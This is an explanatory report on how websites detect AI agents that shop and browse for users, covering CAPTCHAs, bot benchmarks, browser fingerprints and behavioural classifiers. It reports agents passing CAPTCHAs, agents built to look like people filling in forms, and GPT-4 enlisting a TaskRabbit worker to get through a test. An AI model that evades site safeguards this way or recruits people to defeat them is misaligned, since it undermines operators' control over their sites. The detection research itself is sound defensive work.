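# Bot detection and AI agents that act for users

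## Bots, agents and what a website can see

A bot is any program that visits a website without a person operating it step by step. Search engines use bots to read the web, and thieves use them to try out stolen passwords. For about two decades, websites have run bot detection, which is software that tries to tell bots from people and turn away the unwelcome ones. An AI agent is a newer kind of bot, built on a language model, that carries out tasks on websites at a user's request, such as comparing flights or paying a bill. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an early one called Operator in January 2025. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind it, which OpenAI trained to use the buttons, menus and text fields that people see on a screen, so websites didn't need to build anything special for it. This creates a conflict, because the agent uses pages made for people,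 and the defences on those pages are meant to keep programs out.

Suppose a customer asks Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, to buy a particular pair of running shoes from a small online shop. Muse has its own cloud computer with a browser. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can fill out forms, checks with its user before a purchase, and can pay with a single-use card number. PPC Land reported that Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected Muse's code, found three ways it can pay, depending on the shop. Two use interfaces built for software, at Shopify and at the payment company Stripe. In the third, Muse opens the checkout page in its browser and types the card details into the form there. It would use this third method at the shoe shop, which has only a form.

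### What reaches the server

The shop's server first gets a network address (an IP address), which it needs in order to reply. Muse's address would look odd for a shopper. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 99.3 percent of Muse's requests in a sample taken by the bot-detection company DataDome came from cloud and content-delivery networks. A shop that distrusts data-centre addresses could reject Muse on this evidence alone. It would also turn away some people, since companies route their employees' traffic through proxies and many individuals use a VPN, which passes their traffic through a shared server. Cloudflare, which sells bot detection and runs a network in front of more than a fifth of the web, gives an example in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). A site that allows each client ten requests a second may guess that one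 busy address belongs to a VPN and allow that address a hundred. The site cannot tell from the requests whether they come from ten people or one program.

The browser and server then set up encryption in an exchange called TLS. Different software does this in slightly different ways, and detectors compare the pattern with those of known browsers. A crude script may fail this check. Muse uses a real browser, so the shop can learn at most that a browser is connecting.

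Browsers and bots send a user-agent string with each page request, a line that names the visiting software. Whoever runs the software can write anything in it. Early in 2026, DataDome reported 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of Meta's crawler and 7.9 million that falsely used ChatGPT-User, the name ChatGPT uses when it fetches pages for its users. Even an accurate string can fail to distinguish an agent from a person. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) explain in *FP-Agent* that many agents run in a browser based on Chromium, the open-source code under Google's Chrome, and so send the same generic string as a person's browser.

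A browser also sends a site any cookies the site has stored in it. These are small pieces of data that let a shop recognise a returning customer. A cloud browser may have none of the customer's cookies, so the shop may not recognise someone who has bought from it for ten years. OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* states that the browser keeps separate cookies and uses no sign-ins from the user's device. The agent can sign in, and *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest agents can do so through a password manager. But a correct password shows only that the visitor has the password, which people who break into accounts also have.

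Scripts on the page can record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer, and can collect the technical details that make up a browser fingerprint. The shop may also set a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. These checks can help the shop judge whether software is operating the page, but not whether a customer sent it, because they don't detect the customer's instruction to Muse. Finally, the shop receives a working card number that it has never seen before, because a payment service generated it for this one order.

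The shop must now accept the order, check it further, or refuse it. It would see much the same activity from a thief testing stolen cards. PPC Land quotes Brent W Peterson, who writes about commerce by agents, as saying that to merchants, an agent typing card details into a form "looks like the spam bots they have been fighting for years." The shop loses a sale and annoys a customer if it wrongly refuses the order, and may ship shoes to a fraudster if it wrongly accepts.

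Better software at this one shop would not solve the problem, because web clients are "unauthenticated by default", in Cloudflare's phrase. A server will answer any program that sends a valid request, without establishing who sent it. This let people build new browsers, search engines and screen readers without asking every site first. But it also means that a site has to infer who or what is visiting from evidence that mostly comes from the visitor's own machine.

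Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* that commercial detectors sort traffic into human and bot and have no class for an agent. Muse in the shoe shop is a program sent by a paying customer. The shop would be correct to label it a "bot" but still wouldn't know what to do with it.

### Four kinds of AI traffic, and robots.txt

Most of the AI programs that visit the shop will not be buying anything. Wang and colleagues divide AI bots into four kinds:

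- Training crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, collect pages in bulk as material for training language models.
- Search crawlers, such as Anthropic's Claude-SearchBot, also collect in bulk, for an index that an AI search service consults later.
- Assistants fetch a page at the moment a user asks something that the page may answer. The AI search company Perplexity does this under the name Perplexity-User.
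- Browsing agents operate a browser: they click, type and, if the user agrees, pay.

Pogorelec notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon each use separately named bots for training, search and fetching, so a site can admit one and refuse another. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear object in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that Google uses a single bot to gather pages for both search and AI products, so a publisher cannot refuse the AI use and stay in search. They write for Cloudflare, which sells tools for refusing bots, but the objection holds regardless. A site cannot use bot names to block an agent in an ordinary browser, because the agent's requests carry the browser's name.

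Robots.txt has the same gap. It is a text file at the top level of a site, in which the owner lists bots by name and the pages each should leave alone. Nothing enforces the file, so it works only if the bot's operator makes the bot fetch it, read it correctly and comply. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which AI bots ignored the file or followed it only under some conditions, and others that found site owners often set it up wrongly. A site can also write one rule for all bots, but it would affect Muse or Comet only if the company behind the agent regarded it as a bot for this purpose, and not as a browser with a user.

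### On the user's machine or in a cloud

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent, and it runs on the user's own computer. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote machine and can keep working after the user shuts the laptop. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) introduced Dots in September as always-on agents, each with its own cloud computer. In December the company extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an agent that detects a price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. Muse also runs in the cloud. OpenAI's one local browser of this kind, Atlas, was due to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser*.

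If the customer had used Comet to buy the shoes, nearly everything in the shop's record would have been different. The request would have come from her home connection with a generic user-agent string, and Wang and colleagues conclude that those two signals cannot distinguish such an agent from a person. The browser might well have held her cookies and an open session at the shop, which would have identified her as a known customer. Only the fingerprint or the behaviour on the page could have revealed the agent.

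Websites treat a cloud agent as suspicious from the start. OpenAI warns users that a site may block the cloud browser even when the site works normally in their own browser. A rule based on IP addresses detects where the agent's computer is, so it stops a cloud agent and admits one running on the user's computer, even if the same person sent both to buy the same shoes.

However, agents that run in the cloud are easier to verify for a site that wants to serve them. Their traffic comes from machines controlled by one company, which can vouch for it by publishing the machines' addresses or by signing requests under a draft standard called Web Bot Auth. OpenAI already tells site operators how to allow its cloud browser.

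How well agents blend in depends partly on who is looking. PPC Land describes Muse's browser route as designed to be indistinguishable from a person filling in a form. Yet Pogorelec reports that DataDome attributed 29.1 million requests to Muse in its first twelve days of full availability, so a company watching for Muse could recognize it from something in the traffic. In the same data, ChatGPT's cloud browser produced the most agent traffic in September, and Comet's traffic had fallen 65 percent since July. Users may be moving to cloud agents, though part of the change may be that cloud agents are easier to count.

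### What the defences were built against

Sites did not put up these defences to keep out shoppers' helpers. They had particular abuses in mind:

- Credential stuffing: a bot tries user names and passwords stolen from one site on the sign-in pages of many others, because people reuse them.
- Ticket scalping: bots buy up tickets or scarce goods within moments of release, for resale at a higher price.
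- Bulk scraping: a bot copies a whole catalogue, price list or archive, often for a competitor or a data seller.
- Fake accounts: a bot opens accounts by the thousand, to send spam, post reviews or collect sign-up offers.
- Ad fraud: bots load or click advertisements that no person sees, and the advertiser pays for them.

The security company Thales attributed 40 percent of all traffic in 2025 to bad bots, up from 37 percent the year before, and counted 17.2 trillion blocked bot requests, according to eWeek's *Bots Now Outnumber Humans Online as Chrome Becomes Their Top Disguise*. Much of that automation runs through sign-in screens, checkouts and booking tools.

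Agents acting for users mostly browse, but they also have to visit the pages that sites guard most closely. In DataDome's sample of Muse traffic, 8.9 percent of requests reached login, payment, account-creation, cart or form pages, and 81 percent of those went to forms. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of a study of traffic in 2025, reports a similar pattern for agents in general, with 77 percent of their interactions on product and search pages and the rest on account pages, sign-in and transactions.

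### How much of the traffic is automated

PPC Land reported that bots made 57.4 percent of the requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network in the week to 5 June 2026. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had said in March that bots would not overtake people until 2027. The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web* later put bots' share at nearly 58 percent.

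Cloudflare's *Worldwide Overview* defines the headline figure as a share of HTTP requests for HTML pages, the documents that hold a page's text and structure. It excludes images, video and the data that phone apps fetch. A person's browser requests many of these extras with every page, while a crawler that collects only text can skip them, so counting only pages raises bots' share. *Cloudflare Radar Special Report* (Weiss, 2026) shows that in the first quarter of 2026 bots made more than half of the requests for HTML pages on Cloudflare's network, but 30.5 percent of all its web traffic. Fastly, a rival network, put bots at roughly 29 percent of all requests in the third quarter of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Fastly report finds bot traffic now makes up nearly a third* (2025). Both of these broader shares are about half the headline figure.

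The 57 percent covers every kind of bot, including search engines' crawlers and tools that check whether a site is up. It is a worse mistake to read it as the share of AI agents, as SiliconANGLE (2026) did when the figure came out, attributing all of it to "agentic bots". Prince called the data "a bit messy". Weiss and colleagues report that among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, 52 percent of requests in June 2026 were for training AI models, up from 22 percent in spring 2025, and over 36 percent came from bots with several purposes. Training crawlers do not act for users. The mixed-purpose bots combine training and search with some agent use, and a site cannot tell which of the three a given request serves.

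Agents that operate a browser for a user make up a very small part of the total but are growing fast. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* puts them at 1.7 percent of AI-driven traffic in December 2025, after growth of nearly eighty-fold in a year. DataDome's more recent count of "AI agent traffic" consists largely of crawlers, and two Meta crawlers made about half of the nearly 25 billion requests it counted in the third quarter of 2026. Browsers driven by agents made 58.2 million requests in September, up from 12.5 million in August, and Muse accounted for a third of them. If the quarter's requests were spread evenly over its three months, these browsers made about 0.7 percent of September's. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) calls AI agents the fastest-growing part of the company's automated traffic.

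The companies behind these counts sell defences against bots, so the larger numbers call for some caution. Counts of agents, however, are more likely to be too low than too high. Fortune (2026) points out that detection systems can count only traffic that declares itself automated or matches a known signature. An agent that runs in its user's own browser and does neither is counted as a person.

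## CAPTCHAs and what passing one shows

In a classic CAPTCHA, the visitor types a word shown in warped letters. The name stands for Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart. An online poll shows why sites wanted such a test. In November 1999, the technology site Slashdot asked its readers to name the best graduate school in computer science, and students at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times. MIT students responded with their own program. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) describe the poll in *CAPTCHA*, the paper that gave the test an exact definition.

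### The definition of 2003

In that paper, a CAPTCHA is a program that generates and grades tests that most people can pass but current computer programs cannot. Relying on one means assuming that programs cannot pass the test and inferring that a visitor who passes is a person.

Von Ahn and colleagues make "can pass" precise by defining a visitor's success as the probability that the test accepts it, over the random choices that both the visitor and the test make. In a CAPTCHA, at least a fraction α of people must have success greater than β, and any program with success greater than η must be usable to solve a hard AI problem. A problem counts as hard if no current program solves a set share of its instances within a set time, and AI researchers agree that such a program would be difficult to write. In a CAPTCHA that shows warped words, that problem is reading distorted text.

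The claim that programs cannot do the task was an assumption about the programs of the day, backed by the consensus of a field rather than a proof. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove a program will fail a test that people pass, because the human brain, seen as a mechanism, is a program that passes it. They add that many AI researchers expected all such problems to be solved eventually. They call the arrangement a "win-win situation" because either the test holds and sites can tell people from programs, or someone breaks it and AI has advanced, though the second outcome does not help a site under attack.

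"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" also proposes repeating a test that programs sometimes pass. If the best program passes one time in ten, two tests in a row cut its chance to one in a hundred. A person who passes nine times in ten still gets through both 81 percent of the time. With enough rounds, and a pass mark between the two success rates, a site can widen any gap as far as it likes. But the number of rounds needed grows roughly with 1/(β − η)², where β is the success rate of people and η is that of the best program. If the gap shrinks from 80 percentage points to 10, visitors face about 64 times as many rounds, and if it closes, repetition doesn't help.

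### From warped words to background scores

*An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2014 automated tools could solve distorted text with more than 99 percent accuracy. Sites responded by warping the text further, which made it harder for people to read too. The United Nations University cites studies by the Baymard Institute in which people failed text CAPTCHAs 8.66 percent of the time on the first attempt, and nearly 30 percent of the time when the answers were case-sensitive.

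Google bought the CAPTCHA service reCAPTCHA in 2009 and later moved to photographs. Version 2 starts with a box to tick. If the other evidence about the visitor is inconclusive, it then shows a grid of pictures and asks the visitor to pick out the buses or the crosswalks. Many people never see the grid. When Searles and colleagues tested version 2, a click was enough for 85 percent of participants on the easy setting and 71 percent on the strict one.

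Version 3 of reCAPTCHA removes the puzzle. It monitors the visit in the background and gives the site a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning the visitor is more likely human. The default pass mark is 0.5, and the site chooses what happens to visitors who score below it. Cloudflare's Turnstile, launched in 2022, also has no puzzle. It runs checks on the browser and, in some settings, shows a box to tick. These two services are now more common than the puzzles. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) examined the landing pages of about 350,000 popular sites and found one of four leading services on 35,786 of them. Version 3 accounted for 67 percent of those, version 2 for 25 percent, Turnstile for 5 percent and the rival service hCaptcha for 3 percent. Sites usually put such checks on inner pages such as sign-up forms, so the true number of sites using them is higher.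 Google has since moved both versions of reCAPTCHA into a product called Google Cloud Fraud Defense.

People still call all of these CAPTCHAs, but a background score doesn't meet the 2003 definition. It sets no task, so its security doesn't rest on a hard AI problem. Von Ahn and colleagues also ruled out any test whose security depends on a secret database or secret code, and a background score depends on unpublished information its provider has about the browser. In the tests by Ousat and colleagues, version 3's score depended on whether the browser carried an established account, regardless of who or what was operating it. Passing now suggests a person because the browser looks familiar, rather than because someone completed a hard task, so the inference has a different weak point.

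### People and programs on the same tests

In a 2023 study, Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds then used on popular sites. They compared the results with the best results by bots that they could find in earlier papers.

| Test | People: seconds | People: correct | Programs: seconds | Programs: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
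| reCAPTCHA, tick box | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA, pictures | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Slider puzzle (Geetest) | 28–30 | no data | 5.3 | 96% |

Searles and colleagues conclude that programs can beat people on both speed and accuracy across these types. The table gives slightly weaker support for that conclusion, partly because the programs faced different puzzles, in different years. For distorted text, "correct" means that participants who saw the same image agreed on the answer, and average agreement rises from 65 to 85 percent when capitalization is ignored. The tick box figures match the shares of participants whom Google let through on a click alone, so they hardly measure skill. On the picture grids, the program is only four percentage points more accurate, and its time falls within the human range.

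Even a near-tie breaks the test, though, because the 2003 scheme works only if people do clearly better than programs. With people at 81 percent and the program at 85, more rounds would help the program.

A year later, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) of ETH Zurich reported in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* that their program passed the picture-grid test every time on Google's demonstration page, where earlier programs had managed 68 to 71 percent. "We are now officially in the age beyond captchas", they wrote. The program needed 2.71 challenges on average before Google accepted it, while a human tester working under the same conditions needed 3.50. The difference could be chance (p = 0.11), and only one person was tested, so the experiment doesn't establish that programs are better. But the person showed no advantage over the program, and the test depends on people having one. The program's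 model named the right object first in only 82.4 percent of the pictures, but Google gives visitors another try after a mistake, so a program that misreads some pictures can still get in. Plesner and colleagues also found that reCAPTCHA version 2 relied heavily on cookies and browsing history to decide who was human, so passing didn't depend on the pictures alone.

Two years later, in September 2026, Anthropic published a security report with a transcript of its model Claude attempting an image test. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a news account of the attempt, and *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) also covers it. The model, which is so capable that Anthropic restricts access to it, had to find the one shape that didn't match the others. It went over the same images repeatedly, expressed doubt about its answers, and took so long that the challenge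 expired. One transcript doesn't establish a failure rate, and a site that relies on such a test needs programs to fail it in general. Still, the case is a reason not to assume that a model that can do graduate mathematics will solve any puzzle meant for children.

Another defence of CAPTCHAs doesn't depend on their original premise, which no longer holds. hCaptcha (2026) argues that its challenges remain useful because they slow attacks down and make them more expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, holds that this was always the purpose, and that the premise was "economic rather than cryptographic". Von Ahn and colleagues instead define a CAPTCHA as a cryptographic protocol, but Rijo's account may better explain why sites still use one. A small expense per visit matters to someone testing a million stolen passwords but hardly at all to someone buying a pair of shoes. hCaptcha sells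 the challenges, so its claims about their value need outside support. If a CAPTCHA's purpose is economic, passing it shows only that the visitor spent the money or effort needed to get through.

### The October 2026 benchmark

Proof of Human, which sells its own bot detector, published the most recent comparison, *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents in 2026*, in October. It tested five detection systems against three AI agents and two scripted bots, with 20 runs for each pairing. hCaptcha flagged 16, 0 and 6 percent of the three agents' runs, reCAPTCHA v3 flagged 95, 100 and 72 percent, and Turnstile flagged none.

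Twenty runs can establish only large differences. If Turnstile really caught 14 percent of visits by one of these agents, it would still miss twenty in a row about one time in twenty, so its score of zero shows that it rarely catches them, not that it never does. The 72 percent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50 to nearly 90 percent. hCaptcha's 16 percent for one agent and 0 for another amount to about three detections against none, a difference that chance could produce. (With exactly 20 scored runs, every percentage would be a multiple of five, so some pairings must have had a different number.) Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between Turnstile and reCAPTCHA v3.

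The commercial interest matters more for the design of the test than for the arithmetic, because a seller decides which agents to run, on which pages, and what counts as a detection. Roundtable's earlier *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* shows how much the definition of a detection can affect the results. It tested five systems, including the company's own, which is also called Proof of Human. Each system faced 150 sessions on tasks such as filling in a sign-up form or writing a product review, divided equally among scripted bots, browser automation tools and AI agents. Detection rates ran from 33 to 87 percent. Roundtable's product came first, reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha came next, and Turnstile was one of the bottom two. But Roundtable counted a session as caught whenever hCaptcha displayed a puzzle, unless the agent solved it. Many agents refused to try, and most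 of those that tried succeeded easily, so the company calls its hCaptcha result an upper bound. The two benchmarks also used different visitors, so their results don't show a trend.

Roundtable also admits that it did not measure false positives, meaning how many people each system would have turned away. A detection rate is incomplete without that number, because a system that flagged everyone would score 100 percent. If reCAPTCHA v3's score depends on an established account and a browsing history, it may be catching agents because their browsers are new. It might then also flag a person using a new laptop.

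Turnstile's score of zero has a simpler explanation. Roundtable describes Turnstile as relying mainly on device and network signals, and the agents Roundtable tested use real browsers. Turnstile was built to check for a real browser, so it worked as designed when it let these agents through.

### Ability, personhood and authority

A site may want to know whether a visitor has human-level ability, is a person, or has authority to do what it is doing. For most of the CAPTCHA's history, one test could stand in for all three questions, because only people could read the warped words and most of them were acting for themselves. The same test can't settle all three for AI agents, which may be able to pass it without being people and may or may not have a user's authority to act.

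A puzzle directly measures only ability, and only a narrow part of it, such as picking out buses. Failure is even less informative, as the Claude transcript suggests. Von Ahn and colleagues noted in 2003 that colour-blind people might do badly on a test that relied on colour. Sites rarely care about ability itself. They used it as a clue that the user was a person, and it stopped being a good clue once programs had the same ability.

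CAPTCHAs were originally meant to show that a visitor was a person, but even when programs couldn't solve the puzzles, passing one didn't prove this, because someone else could solve it for the visitor. Searles and colleagues describe CAPTCHA farms, sweatshop-like businesses that pay people to solve tests for bots. An industry study quoted by *Problems*, an anonymous page on proof of personhood, found that many services now combine AI with paid human solvers, and in an early test, GPT-4 enlisted a worker on the errands site TaskRabbit. In all these cases a person did the task, but that person wasn't the visitor the site was trying to check, which was a program. A background score estimates how closely a visit resembles others that the provider trusts, and doesn't test whether the visitor is a person.

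A CAPTCHA doesn't show whether a visitor is authorized to act. In the shoe shop example, a thief who types in a stolen card number by hand passes because he is a person. Muse, sent by the customer who owns the card, is a program, so a strict enough test would stop it. In both cases the test correctly distinguishes people from programs, but the shop makes the wrong decision about whom to serve.

What a site needs to check depends on the page. A checkout requires authority to make the purchase, which an AI agent may have and a person may lack. A poll requires that each person vote only once, which a CAPTCHA never ensured, even when it kept bots out. A student at MIT could have solved a puzzle and voted, then solved another and voted again.

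### What the tests cost people

Each test is short. In the study by Searles and colleagues, the tick box took a median of 3.7 seconds, while hCaptcha's puzzles took 18 to 32. Average times were 26.7 percent longer when the test interrupted another task, in this case creating an account. Times also rose with age by 0.09 seconds per year, so a 70-year-old would need about 4.5 seconds more per test than a 20-year-old.

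Searles and colleagues ran a separate study to count how many people give up on CAPTCHAs. Of the 574 people who started it, 174 (30 percent) left before the end. Those creating accounts were 120 percent more likely to leave than those who had agreed to solve CAPTCHAs. The study asked for ten CAPTCHAs in a row, so a shop with only one shouldn't expect to lose 30 percent of its customers. However, participants were paid to stay, which may have kept some from leaving.

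The total time people spend on CAPTCHAs is harder to estimate. Cloudflare's *The most-seen UI on the Internet?* (2026) puts the company's volume at 7.6 billion challenges a day. Bots receive many of these, and many others run without anyone noticing. If only one in a hundred took a person four seconds, they would still take up nearly ten years of human time every day.

CAPTCHAs can keep disabled people off a site entirely. The 2003 definition allows for this because it requires only that a test work for a fraction α of people, and it doesn't specify an alternative for the rest. Blind visitors cannot use a picture grid, and the usual substitute is a recording of spoken characters. In an earlier large study that Searles and colleagues cite, people took an average of 28.4 seconds to solve an audio test and 9.8 seconds to solve distorted text. Plesner and colleagues describe work in which programs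 solved audio tests with up to 71 percent accuracy, and they write that reCAPTCHA limits how many audio tests one user can solve as a result. A blind person may therefore run out of attempts, while a sighted person who has trouble with a grid gets another one. Cloudflare says it redesigned its challenge pages in 2026 to meet AAA, the strictest level in the web's accessibility guidelines, which helps with tests a person has to see and operate.

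Plesner and colleagues point out that some people will never have convincing enough browsing data to pass a background score, and that a site using only the score may lock them out at once without telling them why. Many sites therefore fall back on the picture grid when the score is low. The people most likely to see the grid are then those with the least browsing history, and programs can pass it too.

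### Devices and proofs of personhood

If programs can do what people do, a site can ask for something that programs presumably lack, such as a physical device. The visitor proves that it holds a particular phone or security key, so an attacker who wants a thousand accounts has to obtain or rent a thousand devices. This makes creating accounts in bulk expensive again, as puzzles once did. It is no stronger evidence than a solved puzzle that the visitor is human, because it shows only that somebody bought the device. It also excludes people who can't afford the right phone, instead of people who can't see a picture.

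To provide a proof of personhood, an organisation checks that an applicant is a real human being, ideally one who hasn't applied before, and issues a credential that the holder can present to sites. The most common version today uses a photograph of an identity document and a selfie. *Problems* objects that AI now passes this check, and that it collects too much information, since a site that only needs to confirm that a visitor is human also receives the visitor's name and face. Phone numbers and email addresses reveal less, but one person can hold many. *Problems* also quotes a 2024 paper on personhood credentials that calls CAPTCHAs "inadequate against sophisticated AI" and strict identity checks "insufficiently private for many use-cases." Some designs try to meet the privacy objection by putting the proof in an anonymous token.

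The holder of a proof-of-personhood credential can lend or sell it, and the site receives the same proof whoever presents it. Lending may be what an honest user of an agent needs. The customer could let her agent, Muse, present her credential, and the shoe shop would then know that a real person was connected to the order, but not whether she had asked for the shoes.

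## Telling agents from people by browser and behaviour

Most visitors to the shoe shop present no credential and solve no puzzle, so the shop has to judge them by their browsers and by what they do on the page. A browser fingerprint is the set of technical details that any site can read from a browser, such as screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. It describes the machine, is available almost as soon as the page loads and normally stays the same for the whole visit. Behavioural biometrics are patterns in how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer. They describe whoever or whatever is operating the machine, and the evidence builds up during the visit. If a customer hands her own browser over to an agent, the fingerprint may not change, but the typing and scrolling probably will.

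A classifier is a program that turns such evidence into a decision. Researchers collect visits whose origin they know and write each one as a row of numbers, called features, with a label such as "person" or "Comet". A training program then searches for rules that predict the label from the features. Many of the studies below use decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the features. A common method builds hundreds of small trees in sequence, fits each one to the errors left by the trees before it, and adds up their outputs. The trained classifier gives each new visit a score for every label. The site chooses how high the score for "agent" must be before it acts, and a lower threshold catches more agents but also blocks more people.

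### What false positives cost a shop

Suppose 100,000 visits reach a shop's checkout, 1,000 by agents and 99,000 by people, and the shop uses a detector with a detection rate of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. The detector catches 950 agents and blocks 990 people, so the shop turns away slightly more than one customer for each agent caught. If agents make only 100 of the visits, the same detector catches 95 agents and blocks 999 people, which is more than ten customers for each agent caught.

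In general, the number of customers blocked per agent caught is f(1 − p) / (dp), where p is the agents' share of visits, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. When agents are rare, even a perfect detection rate would hardly help this shop, which needs a much lower false positive rate.

Studies usually report precision and recall instead. Recall is another name for the detection rate, and precision is the share of flagged visits that were automated. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either is low. When a classifier has several labels, researchers usually calculate a score for each and average them.

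Precision depends on the share of bots in the traffic. Jarad and Bıçakcı (2026), in *When Handshakes Tell the Truth*, trained a classifier on TLS fingerprints, the patterns that software leaves when it sets up an encrypted connection. It caught 9,842 of 10,043 bad bots and wrongly flagged 336 of 29,037 benign records, for a precision of 96.7 percent and an F1 score of 0.973. Bots made up a quarter of that test. At a checkout where bots made 1 percent of visits, the same error rates would give a precision of about 46 percent, so more than half of the flagged visitors would be benign.

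### Seven agents and 56 students

For FP-Agent, published in May 2026, Wang and colleagues built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping for keyboards and replying to a forum thread. They tested five agents from large companies (Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Manus) and two open-source agents, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 visits. Fifty-six undergraduate volunteers did each task three times on their own computers, which would make 504 human runs, though the paper reports 546. Every visitor got a separate copy of the site at a random address, so the researchers knew who or what had made each visit. Their script recorded 418 browser features and 50 behavioural ones.

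The classifier had to identify each visitor as a particular agent or as a person. It scored an F1 of 0.82 on browser features alone and 0.999 on behaviour alone, and it made no mistakes when it used both.

The browser score of 0.82 mostly reflects confusion between agents. Three of them ran on the same laboratory machines and produced identical fingerprints, so the classifier couldn't distinguish them. It could separate agents from people, but only because the students' computers differed from the laboratory's. Wang and colleagues warn that this separation might not hold in practice. At the shoe shop, Comet would run on the customer's own laptop, and browser features might be much worse at distinguishing the agent from the customer.

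The behavioural score also depends on which tasks the classifier is trained on. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. To get the near-perfect result, a shop would probably need training examples from pages like its own. Browser and behavioural features together still scored 0.93 to 0.97 on the unseen task. However, the training and test visits came from the same computers, so the classifier may have scored well partly by recognising those computers.

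Behavioural data also takes time to collect. The behavioural classifier kept getting more accurate for about as long as most of the agents took to finish a task, so a shop that relied on it might not identify an agent until around the time the agent paid.

### Why the same evidence gives different scores

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.42 for TLS fingerprints, whereas Jarad and Bıçakcı's score of 0.973 suggests that this kind of fingerprint is nearly sufficient. Fayolle and colleagues sent 12 tools, including six AI agents, to test sites with various defences, and recorded 1,383 visits. The human visits were their own, from two computers. Network addresses alone gave an F1 score of 0.54, browser features gave 0.93, and all the technical evidence together gave 0.99, without any data on behaviour.

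The gap between 0.973 and 0.42 is largely because the researchers set out to do different things. Jarad and Bıçakcı separated bad bots from everything else in a public database, where many bots are simple scripts that set up encryption in their own way. Fayolle and colleagues tried to identify which of several tools had made a visit, and most of those tools operate real browsers. Jarad and Bıçakcı say their method cannot distinguish a person from a program driving a real browser, as Muse does.

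Their score may also be too high. After removing well-known crawlers, they labelled a record a bad bot if its "application" field contained the word "bot", and they list the same field among the classifier's features. The classifier could therefore have predicted the label partly from the field that defined it. It gave the most weight to other features, so this may not have mattered much, but a run without that field would show whether it did.

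Fayolle and colleagues found cloud agents easier to identify than local ones. A company's cloud machines are much alike and differ from the personal computers that local agents run on. This helps explain why the browser features used by Fayolle and colleagues scored 0.93 and those used by Wang and colleagues scored 0.82. Several of the agents Fayolle and colleagues tested ran in the cloud, while in FP-Agent all three agents that shared fingerprints were local. The agents' own options for avoiding detection often made them easier to detect, because the altered details didn't match the rest of the fingerprint.

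In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combined network evidence, request timing and behaviour, and identified six agents, people and ordinary crawlers with 100 percent accuracy. The agents' behaviour varied more than FP-Agent would suggest. All seven agents in FP-Agent shared a pattern of pointer use, but not all six in this study did, so a site that assumed the pattern was typical would have misjudged some of them.

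### Giving agents their own label

Choudhary and colleagues trained four detectors to label sessions as either human or bot, using data from people and simulated bots. They then tested the detectors on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Three detectors each labelled between 30 and 39 percent of the sessions as human, and the fourth labelled none as human. They then added a third label, "agent", and trained three kinds of model ten times each. The F1 score for agents was 1.000 in all 30 runs.

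The detectors with three labels did better partly because their training data included examples of the agent, which the two-label detectors' data lacked. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra label, but they acknowledge in a footnote that a two-label detector would catch agents if its training data included them as bots. The third label is also useful because it would let the shoe shop serve Muse and still refuse a script that tests stolen passwords.

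The perfect score also depends on where the data came from. The human sessions came from a public collection of people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agent filled in forms, read pages and signed in to accounts, so a classifier might have learned to recognise the task. Choudhary and colleagues removed the features most closely tied to the task, and the score stayed at 1.000. That answers much of the objection, but it doesn't rule out an effect from the different software used to record the people and the agent.

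Choudhary and colleagues' most useful finding is that the detector relied on traces of the software through which the agent controlled the browser. It could do without all the features they had designed to capture the rhythm of a language model that works out a step and then acts. The detector would probably also flag a shop's own program for testing its checkout if that program used the same control software. The researchers expect it to miss agents that operate a computer in some other way.

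### Why commercial products catch fewer agents

Wang and colleagues turned on two free Cloudflare controls against AI bots and sent all seven agents to their site. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus. It lists Manus in its directory of bots that identify themselves, so it probably blocked the agent by name. Cloudflare also stopped some requests from the companies behind three other agents, but those agents still finished their tasks.

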